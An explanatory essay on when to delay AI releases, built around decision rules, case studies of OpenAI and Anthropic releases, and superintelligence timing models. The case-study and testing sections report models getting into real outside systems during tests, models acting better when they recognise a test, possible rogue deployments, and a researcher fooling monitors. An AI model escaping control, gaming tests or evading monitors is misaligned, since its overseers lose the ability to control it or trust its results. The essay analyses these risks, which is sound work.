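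These results depend on several assumptions. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the benefit or harm increases with its scale. This excludes a technology that is safe up to a certain scale and dangerous beyond it. The firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of the odds that the technology is harmful, while Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic. There is only one firm, so no rival can overtake it while it obeys the cap. Every increase in scale is permanent, which fits published model weights better than a hosted service that the developer can shut down.

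A worst-case guarantee can also reduce benefits in other cases. A firm with good private evidence that its technology is safe must still obey a cap based on what the regulator knows. The less the regulator knows, the more benefits the cap may delay, so the regulator's expertise and access to evidence matter a great deal.

Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by letting a harmful technology become beneficial at a rate that falls as its scale grows. A speed limit is still the best policy in their sense, although the regulator would set it differently.

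They say the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This outcome is evidence that learning by use has been productive, but it is weaker evidence that the call was a mistake at the time, since a risky decision can turn out well. They don't say where the limits on AI should be.

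## Applying the waiting rule to AI releases

AI developers' decisions differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed, and a regulator or developer that limits the pace of AI needs to know which ones are hardest to reverse.

### What undoing would take

The table lists actions from easiest to hardest to undo. Running a system that might escape comes last because of its worst case, although most such runs end when somebody stops the program.

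| Action | What undoing it would require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access for selected users | Closing the accounts of people the developer knows | Whatever those people have already done with the model |
| Hosted access for the public | Closing the service, or repairing it for everyone | The same, for far more users, and the losses of customers who relied on it |
| Open-weight release | Deleting every copy on every computer | Copies that nobody can trace, including altered ones |
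| Publishing a method | Making every reader forget it | The method |
| Running a system that might escape its operators' control | After an escape, finding every copy and repairing every computer it entered | Stolen data, and any copy that nobody has found |

Withdrawing an AI model can disrupt customers even when access is limited. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model became unavailable for a time and Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption. The company later restored access for a set of US organisations, with the US government's approval.

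Nobody can take back published weights or a published method, but the two do harm at different speeds. Anyone with enough computing power can run the weights the same day, while someone who reads about a method still needs data, skill and a model to apply it to. A model falls behind within a year or two, but a method may work on future models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They published only an outline of their method and withheld the weights. Withholding weights or methods achieves less if someone steals the weights or another laboratory rediscovers the method.

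An escape differs from the other actions because the developer does not choose it and may not notice it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January 2026, until August. The company has notified everyone affected, but an organisation can't repair a break-in until someone discovers it.

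These models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, as is usual in such tests. A test meant to inform a release decision can therefore do permanent harm itself. Outside the test environment, METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, thought it plausible that AI agents inside the leading companies had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work without the company's permission.

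### A checklist for one release

In the two-period example, the developer should wait because the expected harm that it avoids, 0.3 × 30 = 9, is more than the 6 that it forgoes. To use this rule for a real release, one has to allow for tests that may miss the harm and for delays of different lengths. A developer that would otherwise publish now should wait if

q × p × H > b × m,

where p is the chance that the model is harmful, H is the size of the harm, q is the chance that the delay would expose a harmful model, b is the benefit lost per month and m is the number of months. The rule leads to four questions.

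1. What do people lose for each month of delay? The answer should include only benefits that the delay destroys. Most of a model's value is usually still there a month later, and if people can already download similar models, they lose little by waiting for one more.
2. How likely is serious harm, and how much would this release add? Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to added harm than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company has no meaningful way to intervene once the weights are out.
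3. Which finding would stop the release, and how likely is the delay to produce it if the model is harmful? If no finding would stop it, q is zero and the delay is a waste.
4. Who bears the harm? If the people who decide do not bear it, their own answers to the other questions may favour releasing too early.

Measuring only the harm that each release adds can miss a large cumulative increase. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, none of them adds much harm, but the public ends up with a far more dangerous model than it had at the start. A developer that measures added harm should therefore also record the total.

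Say the 6 in the example is spread evenly over six months, so that each month of delay costs 1.

| Planned delay | Benefits lost | Chance of exposing a harmful model must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 11% |
| 3 months | 3 | 33% |
| 6 months | 6 | 67% |
| 9 months | 9 | 100% |

Each further month is worth planning only if it adds more than about 11 percentage points to the chance of exposing a harmful model. If one month of tests would expose 40 per cent of harmful models, a second month another 20 per cent, and a third another 8, the developer should plan to wait two months. That is worth 3.4 more than publishing at once, compared with 2.6 more for one month and 3.1 more for three.

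Nobody knows these numbers accurately for a real model, but rough estimates are often enough to apply the rule. If the delay is short and the possible harm is large, it may be worth waiting for even a poor test.

### A developer that bears a third of the harm

So far the developer has counted harm to everybody. Suppose now that it keeps all the benefits but would bear only a third of the loss of 30, and other people would bear the rest. It then compares an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3 with the 6 it would lose by waiting, and releases the model at once. Society would wait, because the full expected harm is 9, which is more than 6. Compared with waiting, releasing now leaves the developer 3 better off and other people 6 worse off on average.

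The developer would make the right choice only if it bore more than two-thirds of the harm, as it might under legal liability. But the developer may not receive all the benefits either, especially if it gives the weights away. Whether it chooses correctly therefore depends on its share of the harm relative to its share of the benefits.

| Developer's share of benefits | Developer's share of harm | What it loses by waiting | Harm it avoids by waiting | Its choice |
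|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 6 | 9 | Wait |
| All | One-third | 6 | 3 | Release |
| Half | One-third | 3 | 3 | Either |
| One-tenth | One-third | 0.6 | 3 | Wait |

A developer in the bottom row can also be too cautious. If the chance of harm were only 10 per cent, releasing the model at once would be better for society, which would lose 6 by waiting and avoid an expected harm of 3. The developer would still wait, because it would lose 0.6 and avoid an expected harm of 1.

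A developer that keeps all the benefits but bears only a third of the harm also has no reason to pay for tests that take a whole period, because it will publish before the results arrive. In the example, society would pay up to 3 for those tests. Publishing a model while its main safety tests are still running is therefore a poor sign, although a company that counted all the harm might do the same if the tests were unlikely to find anything.

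### OpenAI's delays in 2019 and 2025

OpenAI's first well-known delayed release was GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

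The evidence was reassuring, so OpenAI released the full model. It couldn't withdraw the smaller versions, but each one taught it something about how people would use the next, much as a planner might learn by clearing a valley one plot at a time. The delay gave less protection than it seemed to, because two Brown University researchers had published their own replica of the full model in August.

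OpenAI twice postponed its next open-weight language model, gpt-oss, in 2025. The first delay, in June, was because of what the company called an unexpected technical breakthrough, ActuIA reported. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it again to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, according to Gizmodo. He gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The company published the model on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), about three weeks after the planned July launch.

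OpenAI published the worst-case tests by Wallace and colleagues along with the model. Earlier developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, but Wallace and colleagues pointed out that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which attackers can retrain. They considered an attacker with technical skill and several million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further.

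The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, to solve hacking puzzles. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It couldn't match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It did worse than o3 in hacking.

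OpenAI classifies a model as High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below this threshold. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability either, even after this retraining. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

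The tests could have led to a different decision. OpenAI was already treating a more capable hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was not far beyond what its models could do. It is less clear how much of the evidence came from the delay. Wallace and colleagues left the Chinese model Kimi K2 out of the SecureBio tests because Moonshot released it after those tests had finished. That release was on 11 July, the day Altman announced the postponement, so the SecureBio results existed before the delay began. OpenAI's own comparisons with Kimi K2 must have come later.

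Those comparisons made publication look safer, because gpt-oss would add less harm if people could already download a similar model. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also note that they did not retrain the other models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them, which makes the added harm of gpt-oss look larger than it was.

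The delay seems to have been reasonable even though it did not stop the release. At the example's rate of 1 a month, users lost about 0.7 over the three weeks, so the tests needed only an 8 per cent chance of exposing a harmful model to justify the delay. Users probably lost even less, since they could use other open-weight models in the meantime.

The tests had limits that a longer delay might have reduced. Wallace and colleagues did not test for the danger that the model could help improve AI, because they judged it to be far from High capability in that area. Their results also reflect the training methods of 2025, while attackers in later years will have the same weights and better methods. Wallace and colleagues regard poor scores on the hacking tests as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills, but good scores would not have proved that it could carry out real attacks.

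OpenAI had cut some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Removing that much data was therefore not an effective safeguard. This finding did not affect the gpt-oss release, but developers that count on such filtering to make later releases safe should test it first.

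### A restricted release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software, but did not sell access to the public. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic assembled a consortium called Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, to strengthen existing code against attacks by such models. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

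On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. According to Paath's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing*, Anthropic had first tried automatic blocks on risky hacking requests in Opus 4.7, a less capable model.

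The wait changed the decision because Anthropic built better safeguards and other organisations had time to repair their software, both of which reduce the harm that a release can do. It did not show that the AI model was harmless, which is how waiting changes the decision in the two-period model. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. If it reduces the loss from 30 to 20, with a 0.3 chance of harm, it is worth 3 to a developer that would publish in any case. A full checklist should count this gain alongside the gain from learning.

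The new safeguards work only with hosted access, because published weights would not include them. Anthropic continued to restrict Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted, to users who already had access to the Preview.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the delay among safety measures that had cost the company commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the measures were costly, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. In this example, even a self-interested company would wait if it expected to bear a large enough share of the damage, including damage to its own reputation.

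### How informative are present tests?

In the gpt-oss case, the testers pushed a model as far as they could and measured what it could do. Testing what a model would do when it detects no monitoring is much harder, and this is the main question about a system that might escape its operators' control.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this kind of evidence for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for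 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

For a developer deciding whether to wait, q may therefore be small. Suppose the tests would expose only one harmful model in five. If the chance of harm was 30 per cent before the tests, a clean result reduces it only to about 26 per cent. In the example, such tests would justify a delay of less than two months.

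Longer testing may not help much if the tests share a flaw. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and it may do so in every test of the same kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation, since models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also questioned how sensitive the company's tests were and noted that they had missed some minor misbehaviour. A developer that spends three months repeating such tests learns little more than it did in the first week, and would do better to spend the time building different ones.

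The evidence from monitoring is mixed. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. That is reassuring only as long as monitors can read models' planning. Anthropic's report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can limit reversible damage, but preventing irreversible damage requires blocking the action beforehand.

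Companies also limit what outside reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The drawback of this decision not to publish a method is that other people can't check the conclusions.

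Better access did not settle the questions, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This uncertainty makes the threshold less useful for deciding whether to delay a release, since it can stop one only if people can tell when a model has crossed it.

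Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. The chance of learning something decisive may therefore be lowest for the systems whose escape would be hardest to undo. If so, waiting for the results of existing tests has little value, and the argument for delay depends on the prospect of better tests or safeguards.

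### Silence before a release

Companies rarely announce what they are waiting for, so outsiders usually see only a quiet period, then small updates, and occasionally a major new model. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, explains this pattern with the mathematics of investment thresholds.

In Buhai's model, a firm watches a measure of its technical condition and reputation that fluctuates randomly and that customers can't see directly. The firm can make a patch, such as a price cut or a minor improvement, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. It does nothing while the measure stays within a range, patches when the measure falls to the lower limit, and pivots when it rises to the upper one. Each change moves the measure to a chosen point inside the range. A shop that reorders whenever its stock falls to a fixed level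 follows the same kind of rule.

The two conditions that determine the investment threshold also determine the limits. Value matching requires the firm's value at a limit to equal its value at the new point minus the cost of moving there. Smooth pasting requires the slope of the firm's value to be zero at the limit, because the cost of a change doesn't depend on where the firm starts.

The firm also chooses how often to publish test results and other news. When the measure is close to either limit, the firm announces a short pause in publication. Because customers know about the pause, they don't treat the lack of news as a bad sign, and their opinion of the firm changes predictably until the next release. Buhai shows that with these pauses the firm acts exactly at the limits, instead of sometimes acting and sometimes waiting when it is indifferent. Customers adopt the product once their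 opinion of it is high enough.

Buhai finds that debt doesn't affect when a firm releases small updates, provided that a new owner could easily reverse them after a takeover. Debt can distort the timing of a pivot, but the resulting loss is no larger than a new owner's cost of switching. The model also predicts that a firm will publish fewer and more uniform results just before a major release, and then a burst of them. Buhai proposes testing this with companies' release notes and evaluation reports.

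In the model, only the firm and its lenders receive payoffs, and the firm already knows its own condition. It therefore pauses to manage what customers believe, and would do so even if it had no doubts about safety. So silence before a release is not evidence that a developer is testing for harm. OpenAI's postponement in July 2025 is more informative because the company said it was waiting for safety tests and published results that outsiders could examine.

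The model also suits hosted products better than published weights, because a patch to published weights reaches only the people who choose to install it.

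## How long to wait when the harm could be catastrophic

The worst outcome in the release example is a fixed loss of 30, but some AI researchers fear a disaster that would kill everyone. Even then, waiting until the risk is zero may not be best, because people go on dying during the wait and something else might kill everyone first. Several authors have worked out how long a single decision-maker with no rivals should wait under these conditions.

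### The simplest timing rule

These models concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a minimal model that Binder published in 2021. Binder's model compares the background risk of living without superintelligence, which builds up every year, with the one-off risk of launching it.

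Let m be the background hazard rate, the chance per year that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let P be the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe, and suppose that safety research makes P fall at a rate k a year. A successful launch ends both risks for good. The chance of getting there after a wait of t years is

W(t) = e⁻ᵐᵗ × (1 − P).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well. A little more waiting reduces the launch risk at a rate of kP a year, but it also loses a successful future at a rate of m(1 − P) a year. Waiting is better as long as the first rate is larger, so the time to launch is when

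P/(1 − P) = m/k.

The value of success doesn't appear in the rule because it multiplies both sides and cancels out. The starting risk doesn't appear either, since it affects how long to wait but not the risk at which to launch.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every two years, which makes k about 0.35. If the background risk is 2.5 per cent a year, m/k is about 0.07, and the launch should go ahead when the launch risk has fallen to 6.7 per cent, after about 3 years. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the launch should not go ahead until the launch risk is below 0.3 per cent, which takes about 12 years.

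| Wait | Launch risk | Chance of success, background risk 2.5% a year | Chance of success, background risk 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 year | 14% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 years | 7% | 86% | 93% |
| 6 years | 2.5% | 84% | 97% |
| 12 years | 0.3% | 74% | 98.5% |
| 20 years | 0.02% | 61% | 98% |

### Whose lives count

The two background risks suit different moral views. A death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is roughly what an average person alive today faces, since it corresponds to 40 more years of life. It is the right figure for someone who cares only whether people now living reach the good outcome. The 0.1 per cent is an invented figure for the chance that humanity dies out. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would use a figure of that kind, because others can still have the good future when one person dies.

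Two people can agree completely about the technology and still differ by nine years over when to launch it. Each would lose a lot under the other's plan: if the launch waits 12 years, about a quarter of the people in the first column die before it happens, while a launch after 3 years exposes humanity to a 7 per cent risk that further work could have almost eliminated.

Disagreement about the size of the extinction risk matters less. If the risk is 0.01 per cent a year instead of 0.1 per cent, the best wait is six to seven years longer, which is how long the launch risk takes to fall by 90 per cent.

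Readers should be cautious about the model because its rule always recommends launching the system eventually, however dangerous it is. Any constant background risk makes extinction certain in the end, and the model includes no way to escape that risk except superintelligence. If people found another way to reduce the background risk, m would fall and the wait would grow. The 12-year figure also assumes that safety research keeps halving the risk at the same speed, although researchers probably solve the easiest problems first.

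### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom evaluates the launch of superintelligence by how it would affect people now living, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

Its most quoted figure comes from a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom gives people 40 more years on average, which is world life expectancy, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30, and rounded. A successful launch is assumed to hold everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

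(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

This is the NPV rule applied to years of life. It treats the launch as now or never, so it can't show that launching now is better than launching later. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom told a critic that reading the figure as an "acceptable" risk would be misleading, and that the later models exist because this one leaves so much out.

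The limit also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Discounting lowers it too. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less for every year they have to wait for it, 1,400 years counts as about 33 and 40 years as about 18, and the limit falls to 44 per cent.

### Bostrom's waiting times

Once waiting is allowed, Bostrom's rule is almost the same as the simple one. The launch should go ahead when P has fallen to

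(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The simple rule gives m/(m + k). Subtracting m₁ accounts for the years that people live while they wait, which are worth a little. In the example, the wait is 3.2 years instead of 3.1.

The table gives some of Bostrom's best waiting times without discounting. Safety progress is the percentage by which the launch risk falls each year.

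| Launch risk at the start | Progress 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years in the lower left cell. A LessWrong commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula does give 31.4.)

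Waits are longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, and research that achieves almost nothing isn't worth waiting for. The risk can still be high after a short wait. In a version of the model with discounting, a better life after success and some aversion to risk, a planner who starts with a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone and reduces it by 10 per cent a year waits 8.4 years, then launches when the risk is still 21 per cent.

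Discounting at 3 per cent usually lengthens the wait. A planner who starts at 20 per cent with 10 per cent progress then waits 2.6 years instead of 8 months. Discounting had the opposite effect on the ten-year delay considered earlier, making it a mistake, because the effect depends on how life during the wait compares with life after success. If life after success is as good as life now, only longer, discounting greatly reduces the value of the distant centuries but hardly reduces that of the next few decades, which an early launch puts at risk. If life after success is much better, discounting mainly counts against delaying it. In the example where the risk halves every two years, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the wait from 3.2 to 3.5 years if life stays as good as now, and cuts it to 1.3 years if life becomes ten times better.

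People also differ from the average. Under the simple rule, someone with 10 years left to live would launch at once in the same example, while someone with 60 years left would wait more than four years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner.

### A short pause at the end

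Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom argues that researchers can make only limited progress before the dangerous system exists, because they have to study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress should then be very fast for some weeks or months, and slow down as the tractable problems run out.

In one scenario the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The simple rule, rearranged, is to keep waiting while

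k > m(1 − P)/P.

A planner who starts at a 20 per cent risk should work through the first two phases, because the risk is still falling fast enough to outweigh the deaths during the wait. After 1.3 years the risk is about 10 per cent, and more waiting is justified only if k is above 0.21. By then k has dropped to 0.05, so the planner should launch. Bostrom's fuller model also gives 1.3 years. A planner who starts at 5 per cent should launch after 3.6 months, at the end of the first phase.

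Most of the waiting times in this part of the paper are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the dates on which the assumed phases end. The numbers therefore depend on a guess about when research will slow down. The finding that a month of delay achieves most when researchers can work on the finished system is more robust. Bostrom also finds that it can be worth reaching that stage sooner in order to pause there, an approach the paper calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If getting there would normally take five years, with the risk starting at 20 per cent and falling 5 per cent a year, the best plan is to get there at once, if that is possible, and then wait 1.3 years.

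### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. It might come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. It might exempt military projects, which would then grow at the expense of civilian ones, or push the work towards less careful developers. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause on training, so that progress is sudden once the pause ends. A pause meant to last a few months might also become permanent, so the benefits would never arrive.

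Some of these effects change the numbers in the timing rule. If a pause made the world more dangerous, doubling the death rate to 5 per cent a year, the best wait in the example would fall from about 3 years to 16 months. A pause that also kept safety researchers away from the most advanced systems would lower k, and the planner would have to launch at a higher risk.

A LessWrong commenter objected that many of these describe pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. This is true, but governments have to choose among pauses they can carry out, and some of those will fail. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind is a leading developer using up part of its own lead, since that needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. The size of the lead therefore limits how long the pause can last.

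### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper ignores everyone not yet born, and he calls Bostrom's remark about leaving them for future work a "deniability clause". He argues that the remark lets Bostrom disown the reckless advice his calculations lead to, but that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone. Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture. Several of his earlier papers worked out what follows from caring about all future generations.

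Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued there that the conclusion follows from the starting assumption. If only people alive today count, and only AI can greatly extend their lives, they should gamble nearly everything on it. He said that by the same logic, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that governments already care much more about present citizens than about people in future millennia. Habryka agreed that they care less about future people, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

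The commenter who found the misprint gave the best evidence of how much this matters. Suppose people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait for the living alone is 8 months, which leaves them with an expected 1,120 years of life. Giving up a tenth of that allows a wait of 11 years, which cuts the launch risk from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. So critics can overturn the person-affecting view's advice without refuting the view, as long as people care a little about future generations.

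Häggström also objects that the paper measures well-being and neglects what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Jan Kulveit argued similarly on LessWrong that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people who want their grandchildren to be safe also want their parents to live. That works for living relatives, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to have a future.

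The objection about consent is harder to answer. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. The patient decides in the surgery comparison, but a launch would affect everyone, including those who refused. Bostrom replies that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't give a developer the right to act on the result.

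Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine would justify a much longer wait. In the example, cutting the annual death rate from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent lengthens the wait from about 3 years to nearly 10. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and a reader who thinks it fairly likely has reason to distrust the shorter waits. Another commenter pointed out that AI might leave people alive in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death, the model's worst case.

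### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Bostrom's planner accepts risk in exchange for longer life, while Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept for faster growth. In the basic model, AI makes consumption grow very quickly but has a constant chance each year of ending humanity, and society decides how long to run it before switching it off.

The calculation also needs v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Running AI for another year is worth it while the growth rate, here 10 per cent, exceeds the yearly extinction risk times v. If the risk is 1 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 10. With a relative risk aversion of 1, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold. If v starts at 6, it reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are about 50 times richer. The total chance of extinction over those 40 years is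 one in three.

Jones called this result surprising in an article from Stanford's business school. The model is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 5, and since v is already 6, it should never run AI at all. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent but relative risk aversion is 2, so that extra consumption loses its value faster, society should run AI for only about four and a half years and accept a total risk of about 4 per cent.

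Rich people have more to lose and gain less from another dollar, so they are more cautious in the model. Jones also worries about who decides. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, he warns that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

Jones's and Bostrom's results are consistent. Summarizing Jones's paper, Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises a great deal if AI also reduces death rates. Saved lives can compensate for many lost lives, but a fiftyfold rise in income can't, because each additional dollar matters less.

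In this model, society learns nothing from a year without disaster because everyone knows the risk from the start, and waiting doesn't make AI safer. Houlden's post *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) summarises Jones's paper and adds the possibility of pausing AI to work on safety. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, a pause of some length is best in cases that the original results left out.

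### Letting AI into one sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman study a planner who doesn't know how dangerous a technology is but learns more over time. The planner can also choose which sectors of the economy use it. They find that the best policy is gradual adoption, which should typically start slowly and then speed up.

As a simplified example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a disaster is possible at all. If it is, it has about a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, however widely people use the technology, and it damages every sector using the technology. Each sector gains 1 a year from the technology, and the damage ranges evenly from 0 to 250 across sectors. A sector should use the technology while its yearly gain exceeds its expected yearly damage.

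| Years without a disaster | Chance that a disaster is possible | Largest damage worth risking | Share of sectors using the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 17 | 7% |
| 5 | 14% | 37 | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 91 | 36% |
| 15 | 2% | 239 | 96% |

Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the probability of one, so the planner can allow the technology in sectors where a disaster would do more damage. The share of sectors using the technology grows at an increasing rate because the tolerable damage depends on the inverse of this falling probability. In this calculation, a sector can stop using the technology in any year before a disaster. If adoption were permanent, the sector could not respond to later news and should adopt even later.

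Acemoglu and Lensman also find, in a result they call paradoxical, that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. This can happen if, for example, a disaster does lasting damage that grows with productivity. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the present value of that damage is twice as large when it grows at 3 per cent a year as when it grows at 1 per cent, while this year's gain from using the technology is the same. The result matters for AI because fast growth is usually an argument for hurrying. If the harm had a fixed size, however, faster growth would make the technology more worth using.

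Firms that don't pay for all the damage a technology causes adopt it too early. Taxing the technology at the same rate in every sector would help, but it would generally not be enough, because the tax would be too high where a failure does little harm and too low where it does great harm.

### Time to learn and time to repair

Some of these models justify delay by what people learn about a system, and others by the work that makes it safer. Binder's rule and Bostrom's main tables depend entirely on safety work. They assume the launch risk at every date is already known, so waiting reveals nothing new about it and has no quasi-option value. If safety work stopped during the wait, k would be zero and there would be no reason to wait in these models, except where the launch should never happen. Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption depends on learning and doesn't require anyone to make the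 technology safer.

The difference can reverse the advice. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a one-year test would reveal for certain whether it is dangerous. Repairing a dangerous system takes five years and always works. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, people alive today can expect the following:

| Plan | Expected further years of life |
|---|---|
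| Launch at once | 1,120 |
| Test for a year, and never launch if the test fails | 1,101 |
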